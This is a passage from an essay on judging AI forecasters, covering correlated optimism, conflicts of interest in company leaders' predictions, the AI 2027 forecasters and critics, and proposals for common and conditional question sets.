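A forecaster's run of good results may also reflect a general expectation of fast progress. Epoch AI's survey found that people who expected advanced AI soon also gave higher forecasts for benchmarks. When progress is faster than most people expected, such a person may beat the average on ten questions in a row, but those ten results are close to a single piece of evidence. Similarly, the experts' optimism in the 2022 tournament helped them on AI questions but hurt them on climate technology. The informative questions are those that someone expecting fast progress could get wrong, such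 as consumer use of agents or China's response. *AI 2027* was right about consumer use and wrong about China, which suggests some skill beyond optimism, though two questions are too few to tell how much.

Forecasts by company leaders need separate treatment. Leaders know about unreleased models, which should make them more accurate, but they also gain investment and staff when people believe them. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. Leaders can also help their predictions come true. When Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months, he was partly describing what Anthropic was trying to build. If that happened, it would show that the company had carried out its plans, but it would be weaker evidence that Amodei could predict things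 outside the company's control.

Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for committing to a prediction, but criticizes it for leaving the term too vague and making no predictions about intermediate steps. Without such predictions, outsiders had little to check until the deadline was close.

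Independent forecasters have their own aims. The *AI 2027* forecasters now call for a pause or a substantial slowdown in AI development, and their short timelines make that case more urgent. Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* argued in March 2026 that such forecasts were very inaccurate and had mainly served as free publicity for AI companies. Later developments in mathematics and coding have counted against the first claim, but the second could be true even if the forecasts are accurate.

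### Putting individuals on a common question set

Many of these problems would be less serious if well-known forecasters answered the same questions on the same day. They could not then choose only favourable subjects or reinterpret their claims afterwards, and late forecasters would not gain from having seen newer models. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a survey by AI Futures Project, does something like this with questions on benchmarks, revenue, coding uplift and public opinion. But every question is optional, so people can still skip hard ones. A fair comparison would need a core set of required questions that ask for ranges as well as medians, including some that optimists about AI progress could get wrong.

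Splitting an individual's scenario into separate questions would lose the connections between events that make it worth reading. Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% chance to AI automating coding by some date and a 50% chance to research speeding up sharply soon afterwards. The first thinks automation would cause the speed-up and nothing else would, so the chance of both is 50%. The second thinks the two are unrelated, so the chance of both is 25%. Their answers to the separate questions will always get the same scores, but if coding is automated, the first forecaster will be certain of a speed-up and the second will still give it a 50% chance.

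Conditional questions can capture some of the dependence between events, but there are too many to ask them all. Twenty events make 190 pairs, even before counting groups of three. Scenario writers are well placed to identify the few links their argument depends on most. In *AI 2027*, one is how quickly superintelligence follows once AI has automated coding. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for that interval was about one year and Lifland's was about two. Asking a panel the same conditional question would show whether other experts disagree with the scenario at this step or an earlier one.
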